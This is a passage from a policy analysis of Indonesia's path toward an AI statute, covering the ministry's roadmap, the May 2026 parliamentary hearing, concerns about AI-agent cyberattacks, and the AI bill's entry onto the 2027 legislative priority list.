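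Noer and Putra mainly object that Indonesia could not enforce a strict law. Regulators are still building expertise, and many of the AI tools and cloud services that Indonesians use belong to foreign companies, which limits the reach of national law. The Grok case is partial evidence against this, since X gave written commitments after the ministry blocked the service. But blocking works best against a well-known product whose failures anyone can see. Checking the risk assessments of hundreds of less visible systems would take staff and technical skill that a statute alone does not provide.

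The same limit applies to an independent AI regulator. A statute could protect its head from dismissal, define its powers and stop a president from abolishing it by decree. But if the statute left the regulator's creation to a later presidential regulation, the body could stall, as the data protection agency has. To avoid this, the DPR would have to create the regulator in the statute, with a deadline and a budget.

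A statute would also give the DPR a vote. Members of all eight party groups could propose changes and would have to take a public position on the result. The government can reply that it consulted widely, as the task force involved 443 members from government, universities and industry, according to Fitrianggraeni and Putri. In a consultation, however, officials decide which comments to keep.

### The hearing of 25 May 2026

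Commission I's Digital Space working committee examined the roadmap at a public hearing with experts and academics. Laksono said it was still too "normative", apparently meaning that it listed aims without saying how to achieve them. He also said that its funding was unclear, that it did not explain how Indonesia would depend less on foreign AI and infrastructure, and that it did not make AI safety a main pillar, according to DPR RI (2026). He asked whether the roadmap would make Indonesia a player in AI or just an orderly user of other countries' systems.

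His complaint about funding is consistent with the white paper that Juwita described in 2025. It set a timeline of 2027 to 2029 for creating the Sovereign AI Fund but included no estimate of how much money the fund would need.

Laksono also took up one expert's criticism that the roadmap's task force was too advisory, and added that a single minister would struggle to coordinate so many ministries. The ministry has already run into this problem because, as Noer and Putra report, parts of its proposals cover fields that other ministries regulate. Noer and Putra still consider the task force essential. Both views can be right, because the ministries need somewhere to settle their differences, but a body that only monitors and proposes cannot make them do so.

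The criticism on safety is less fair if both drafts are read together. Meutya Hafid said in October 2025 that the government chose to regulate ethics, safety and security first, and the ethics draft covers these subjects. Still, a draft built on self-assessment falls short of the strong supervision that Laksono wanted from the start.

The president could fix all of these faults without a statute by adding a budget, putting a more senior official in charge of the task force and writing firmer safety rules for government agencies. The hearing therefore shows that Laksono was unhappy with the draft, but not that he wanted a law instead.

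His earlier position was also ambiguous. Budiman records that in 2025 he called for a dedicated regulation on the use of AI, as a clear and adaptive legal framework. The source is an August 2025 ministry press release about the coming consultation on the roadmap. The Indonesian word *regulasi* can mean a statute or a lower rule, and in that context he may well have meant the ministry's own drafts.

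Budiman's paper favors a presidential regulation but does not compare it with a statute or discuss penalties. It advises Commission I to push the government to build a legal framework, without suggesting that the commission write one. It also states that a roadmap would be practical as well as normative. Four months later, Laksono found the draft roadmap too normative, which suggests that, at least in his view, it had not met the research service's expectations.

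The ministry was revising the draft by 11 June, less than three weeks after the hearing. The hearing may not have prompted the revision, since Meutya Hafid spoke of talks with US companies and the DPR's summary of the hearing mentions no recommendation to the ministry.

### Sovereignty and attacks by AI agents

By November 2026 the ministry was describing the problem of foreign dependence much as Laksono had. Nezar Patria warned that Indonesia could become locked in to a few global suppliers, or that one of them could use a "kill switch" to cut off a service. *Wamen Nezar* (Prayoga, 2026) reports his argument that storing data in Indonesia was not enough if a foreign company controlled the model that processed it. He did not want Indonesia to make everything itself, but he wanted it to be able to develop its own models and set limits on how others' technology is used. The two men agree on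 the goal but differ over whether the roadmap provides a credible way to reach it.

Nurul Arifin used the word sovereignty for a different danger when she spoke about the commission's 15 June 2026 working meeting with the National Cyber and Crypto Agency (BSSN), which protects the country's networks. She said AI attack tools can adapt, find weaknesses and plan long-lasting intrusions without direct human control, and that AI can also shape opinion on sensitive geopolitical issues. She asked for strong regulation and supervision, common security standards across agencies and more trained staff, according to VOI's *Nurul Arifin*.

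She did not say whether the regulation should be a statute. Her argument supports the cybersecurity bill at least as much as an AI law, because a hospital needs to keep attackers out whether or not they use AI. Building Indonesian models, as Laksono and Nezar Patria want, would do little to reduce this threat, since attackers could still use foreign ones.

On 8 November BSSN issued a security warning. The next day the ministry sent three advisory letters to users of the national data centre and the government cloud, officials who manage government domain names, and public-sector operators of electronic systems. It asked them to strengthen security, watch network activity and prepare for incidents. Nezar Patria said on 10 November that attackers around the world were using AI agents and that the ministry was waiting for BSSN's advice, according to Almira (2026) in *Komdigi dan BSSN Siapkan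 Langkah Atasi Lonjakan Serangan Siber*.

Two days later, the ministry was preparing rules on attacks by AI agents and working with BSSN, according to CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026). If the rules take the form of a ministerial regulation, the ministry could issue them well before the DPR passes a statute, and they could set out how operators should secure their systems. They could not create a new crime of attacking a network with an AI agent, so prosecutors would have to rely on existing offences until the DPR passed new ones.

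## How the AI bill reached the 2027 legislative programme

On 17 November 2026, Commission I asked the DPR's Legislation Body (Baleg) to include an AI bill in the 2027 legislative programme. By 8 December the bill appeared to be in the programme. Inclusion allows work on the bill to go ahead, but most of the steps towards making it law come later.

### How bills get onto the list

The national legislative programme (Prolegnas) sets out the statutes that the DPR and the government intend to write. It has a five-year list covering the DPR's term and a shorter priority list for each year. The DPR adopted the first lists of the current term on 19 November 2024. Its decision, *Program Legislasi Nasional Rancangan Undang-Undang Tahun 2025-2029* (2025), contains 176 bills for the term and 41 priorities for 2025, none of which mentions AI in its title.

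Each entry gives a bill's title and its sponsor, which must prepare the draft and the supporting academic study. The sponsor can be the DPR, the government or the Regional Representative Council (DPD), which represents the provinces. For the DPR's own bills, the priority list also shows whether a commission, Baleg or individual members will do this work.

Baleg gathers proposals from the commissions and the DPD and adds its own. A working committee sorts them, Baleg agrees on the list with the Ministry of Law and the DPD, and the full DPR votes on it in a plenary session. The 2024 decision has thirteen criteria, ranging from bills that the constitution requires to bills that meet the public's "aspirations and legal needs". The latter could justify almost any proposal.

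The lists also change during the year. On 20 May 2026 the plenary expanded the five-year list to 198 bills and that year's priorities to 68, according to Infobanknews (2026). It also renamed two bills and moved three from government to DPR sponsorship. An AI bill could therefore stay on the programme while its title and sponsor changed.

### The proposal of 17 November

Dave Laksono, the commission's deputy chair, presented at the Baleg meeting alongside the chair of Commission II, according to Okezone's *Pimpinan Komisi DPR Ikuti Rapat Penyusunan Prolegnas 2027* (2026). He asked for a bill titled *RUU tentang Kecerdasan Artifisial* (Bill on Artificial Intelligence). His earlier calls for *regulasi* could have meant a presidential regulation, but he was now clearly asking for a statute.

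He argued that Indonesia urgently needed rules to keep up with the technology and was falling behind other countries. Putra reports that he named Malaysia and Singapore as neighbours with detailed AI rules and said Europe and the United States had gone much further.

Laksono's examples don't all support a single AI statute. The European Union has one, but the United States has no comparable federal law, and Singapore has relied largely on voluntary frameworks. The comparison shows that other governments have been active, but not which legal instrument Indonesia should use.

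He also said the bill could go on the medium-term list if it could not go on the short-term one. The commission was still working on the cybersecurity and broadcasting bills, so it left Baleg to judge how urgent the AI bill was. The request therefore seemed more like a way to hold a place for the bill than a promise to start drafting in January.

Baleg's chair, Bob Hasan, was open to putting the bill on the short-term list if it had an academic study (*naskah akademik*), which explains the problem, reviews existing law and sets out what the new statute should cover. Otherwise, he thought the bill belonged on the medium-term list. His answer suggests he had not yet seen a study, and it is unclear whether the commission had one or a draft text. Budiman's January briefing would not have qualified, since it was short advice on the government's roadmap.

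The other bills the commission discussed are less certain. The cybersecurity and broadcasting bills were already under way. CNN Indonesia's *Komisi I Usul RUU AI Masuk Prolegnas di DPR* (2026) also lists the 2019 law on national resources for defence among its keywords. An amendment to that law, sponsored by Baleg, was on the 2025 priority list, so Laksono may have raised it again, but a keyword is weak evidence that he proposed it for 2027.

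CNN Indonesia calls the AI bill the *RUU Akal Imitasi*. *Akal imitasi* means "imitation mind" and has the same initials as "artificial intelligence."

### From 62 bills to 64

On 25 November, Baleg and the government agreed on 62 priority bills for 2027. The DPR had proposed 45 of them, the government 15 and the DPD two (Al Fiqri, 2026, *Baleg DPR-Pemerintah Sepakati 62 RUU Prioritas 2027, Ini Daftarnya*). The negotiators had already changed the sponsors of some bills, for example by moving one on public procurement from the government's list to the DPR's.

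*Prolegnas Prioritas 2027* (Asmaaysi, 2026) reports that all eight party groups approved the 62 bills. Martin Manurung, who led Baleg's working committee on the programme, said the five-year list would grow to 210 bills. That was 12 more than in May, and the AI bill may have been one of the additions. It is unclear whether the bill was also among the 62 priorities at that point.

The programme then went to the plenary session of 8 December. The third of nine agenda items was a report from Baleg, followed by a decision on the 2027 priorities and the sixth amendment of the five-year list, according to Harian Jogja's *Rapat Paripurna DPR 8 Desember, Dua RUU Segera Disahkan* (2026). The session had a quorum, with 327 members from all party groups attending. Metro TV's *DPR Rapat Paripurna Pengesahan 2 Undang-Undang* (2026) reports that the session passed laws on statistics and on the chamber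 of commerce, but does not give the result of the vote on the programme.

Shortly after noon that day, Liputan6 published Anugrahadi's *64 RUU Masuk Prolegnas Prioritas 2027, dari AI sampai Pemilu* ("64 bills enter the 2027 priority Prolegnas, from AI to elections", 2026). The headline is good evidence that an AI bill was on the list that day, and the plenary probably approved the list. But the article's summary line says only that the DPR "proposed" bills for the 2027 agenda, so the headline doesn't prove that the vote took place.

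The reason for the two extra bills is also unconfirmed. Baleg may have added the AI bill after 25 November, but the bill could equally have been among the original 62, with two unrelated bills added later. The bill's exact title on the final list and its sponsor are unconfirmed too. Commission I asked for the bill, but Baleg, a group of members or the government could have taken it over.

If the AI bill is now a priority for 2027, either someone had an academic study ready before the meeting, someone produced one within three weeks, or Hasan did not hold to his condition. A bill with a finished study could reach the drafting stage months before one that has only a title.

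### From the list to a law

The table shows the route for a bill that the DPR sponsors.

| Step | What happens | The AI bill on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A commission or another sponsor asks for a place on the programme | Commission I asked on 17 November |
| Agreement | Baleg settles the list with the government and the DPD | They agreed on 62 bills on 25 November; unclear whether AI was among them |
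| Plenary approval | The full DPR votes on the list | On that day's agenda; approval likely but unconfirmed |
| Study and draft | The sponsor prepares both texts | Unclear whether either exists |
| Harmonisation | Baleg checks the draft for conflicts with other laws | No sign that this has begun |
| Adoption as a DPR initiative | The party groups give their views and the plenary votes | Still to come |
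| Government response | The president appoints ministers, who reply with a list of issues | Still to come |
| First-level debate | The DPR and the government negotiate the text | Still to come |
| Second-level debate | The plenary takes the final vote | Still to come |

The commission could ask specialists at the DPR's Expertise Body (Badan Keahlian) to prepare the study and the draft, as any commission, party group or member can, according to the DPR's *Info Legislasi*. After harmonising the draft, Baleg returns it to the sponsor, and the bill goes to the plenary for adoption as a DPR initiative. Five other bills, including changes to the child protection law, were at this stage at the plenary of 8 December.

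Adoption makes the text the DPR's official proposal, but the government still has to agree to it. The president has 60 days to appoint ministers to negotiate. The government then goes through the bill clause by clause and submits a list of issues (*daftar inventarisasi masalah*, or DIM) marking what it accepts, wants to change or wants to delete. The first-level debate largely follows this list. If the government sponsored the AI bill instead, it would send the draft and the DPR's party groups would write the list of issues.

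Komdigi, which has so far worked without an AI law, would probably help write the government's response, giving it a strong say over the bill. It could try to bring the bill into line with its two presidential regulations, particularly if the president has signed them by then. The ministry has no known public position on the bill. The government's agreement to the priority list would not indicate one, because the Ministry of Law negotiates that list for the whole cabinet.

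The president has 30 days after the final vote to sign the bill, and it becomes law even without a signature. Some of the earlier steps may change before the AI bill reaches them. On the day Laksono made his request, the plenary was due to adopt a separate bill on the procedure for making statutes, according to Harian Jogja's *DPR Gelar Paripurna Bahas RUU Pembentukan UU dan RUU Statistik* (2026).

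### Two bills ahead in the queue

Commission I has less time for AI than its request might suggest because it is also working on the cybersecurity and resilience bill. That bill has been under debate since June 2026, and the commission's working committee on it was scheduled to meet on 17 November, the same day as the Baleg session. The government also included the bill among its 15 proposals for 2027, so it evidently expected the work to continue into that year.

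The broadcasting bill has taken longer. It was the first entry on the 2025 priority list, sponsored by Commission I. It seems to have been left off the original 2026 list, because Infobanknews counts it among four bills that Baleg added in May. The plenary adopted it as a DPR initiative on 8 September 2026, according to Metro TV's *4 RUU Ditetapkan Sebagai Usul Inisiatif DPR* (2026).

That was almost 22 months after the bill went on the priority list, and negotiations with the government were still ahead. At the same pace, the AI bill would not become a DPR initiative until the autumn of 2028, a year before the DPR's term ends. An AI bill might move faster because it would not have to rewrite an old law that broadcasters know well, but it would affect far more industries, each with its own objections.

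The three bills also overlap in content. A cybersecurity law has to specify who must secure important systems and report attacks. If an AI law also required companies to report serious failures, a hospital whose AI system was hacked might have to report the attack to two agencies. Earlier drafts of the broadcasting bill covered digital platforms, so rules on labelling AI-made videos could end up in either the broadcasting law or the AI law. Finishing the cybersecurity and broadcasting bills first would make it easier to see what is left for an AI law to cover, but would delay that law.

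### Who would lead

Besides Commission I, the DPR's Inter-Parliamentary Cooperation Body (BKSAP), which manages relations with foreign legislatures, has its own AI working committee. BKSAP could help test Laksono's claims about other countries by asking their legislators how the rules work in practice.

However, BKSAP could not sponsor the bill because the statute on the DPR reserves that right for members, commissions, joint groups of commissions and Baleg. BKSAP's members could still propose a text individually, and Baleg would then have to reconcile it with whatever Commission I produced.

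The DPR's steering body, Bamus, assigns each bill to a commission, Baleg or a special committee, so a bill's sponsor doesn't automatically lead the debate on it. Assignment can take time. In 2022 the plenary adopted a conservation bill as a DPR initiative on 7 July, but the bill did not go to Commission IV for debate until 19 September, according to the DPR's *Evaluasi Prolegnas RUU Perubahan Kedua Prioritas Tahun 2023* (2023).

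Commission I has the strongest claim to the AI bill, because it oversees Komdigi and asked for the law. A special committee could bring in members who deal with health, education and employment, where much of AI's practical use takes place. Baleg would be the obvious choice if speed mattered most, because it recently handled another digital bill quickly.

The One Data bill covers the management and security of national data. The plenary adopted it as a DPR initiative on 21 July 2026, according to CNN Indonesia's *Ketok Palu, RUU Satu Data Indonesia Resmi Jadi Usul Inisiatif DPR* (2026). CNN Indonesia's *Baleg DPR Setujui RUU Satu Data Dibawa ke Paripurna Besok* (2026) reports that Baleg cleared it eleven weeks later, on 5 October, for a final vote the next day. Like the AI bill, it was missing from the original five-year list, so a bill added late can still be debated quickly.

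### How many listed bills become law

Most priority bills do not pass in the year for which the DPR lists them. Of the 67 priorities for 2026, 44 came from the 2025 list (Trikarinaputri, 2025, *List of 67 bills in Indonesian parliament's 2026 Priority Legislation Program*). The 2025 list started with 41 bills, so it must have grown during the year. Baleg settled the 2026 list in September 2025, and some of the 44 bills could still have passed by December, so the number carried over is not an exact failure rate.

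In August 2026 the DPR's speaker, Puan Maharani, said that the DPR and the government had completed 28 laws since the term began in 2024. Commission I had handled three of them, according to Metro TV's *Buka Sidang DPR, Puan Maharani Beberkan Penyelesaian 28 RUU* (2026). Another 14 bills were in first-level debate and 43 were at the drafting stage.

Even if all 28 laws came from the priority lists, they would make up at most about four in ten of the bills listed for 2025 and 2026. The true share is probably lower, because some of the 28 may fall into five open categories, such as treaties, state budgets and the creation of new provinces, in which the DPR can pass bills that are not on the priority list.

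The pace of debate varies widely between bills. The DPR first listed the statistics bill as a priority for 2025, but it passed only on 8 December 2026, after its debate was extended in November. The conservation bill was still in first-level debate in December 2023, 17 months after it became a DPR initiative.

Commission I can work much faster when party leaders and the government want a law. Its revision of the armed forces law was not on the original 2025 priority list, but the DPR added it that February and passed it in March. The AI bill has no comparable support so far. Its main advocate said it could wait for the medium-term list, and his commission has two other bills to finish. The AI bill is therefore more likely to be prepared or debated in 2027 than to become law that year.
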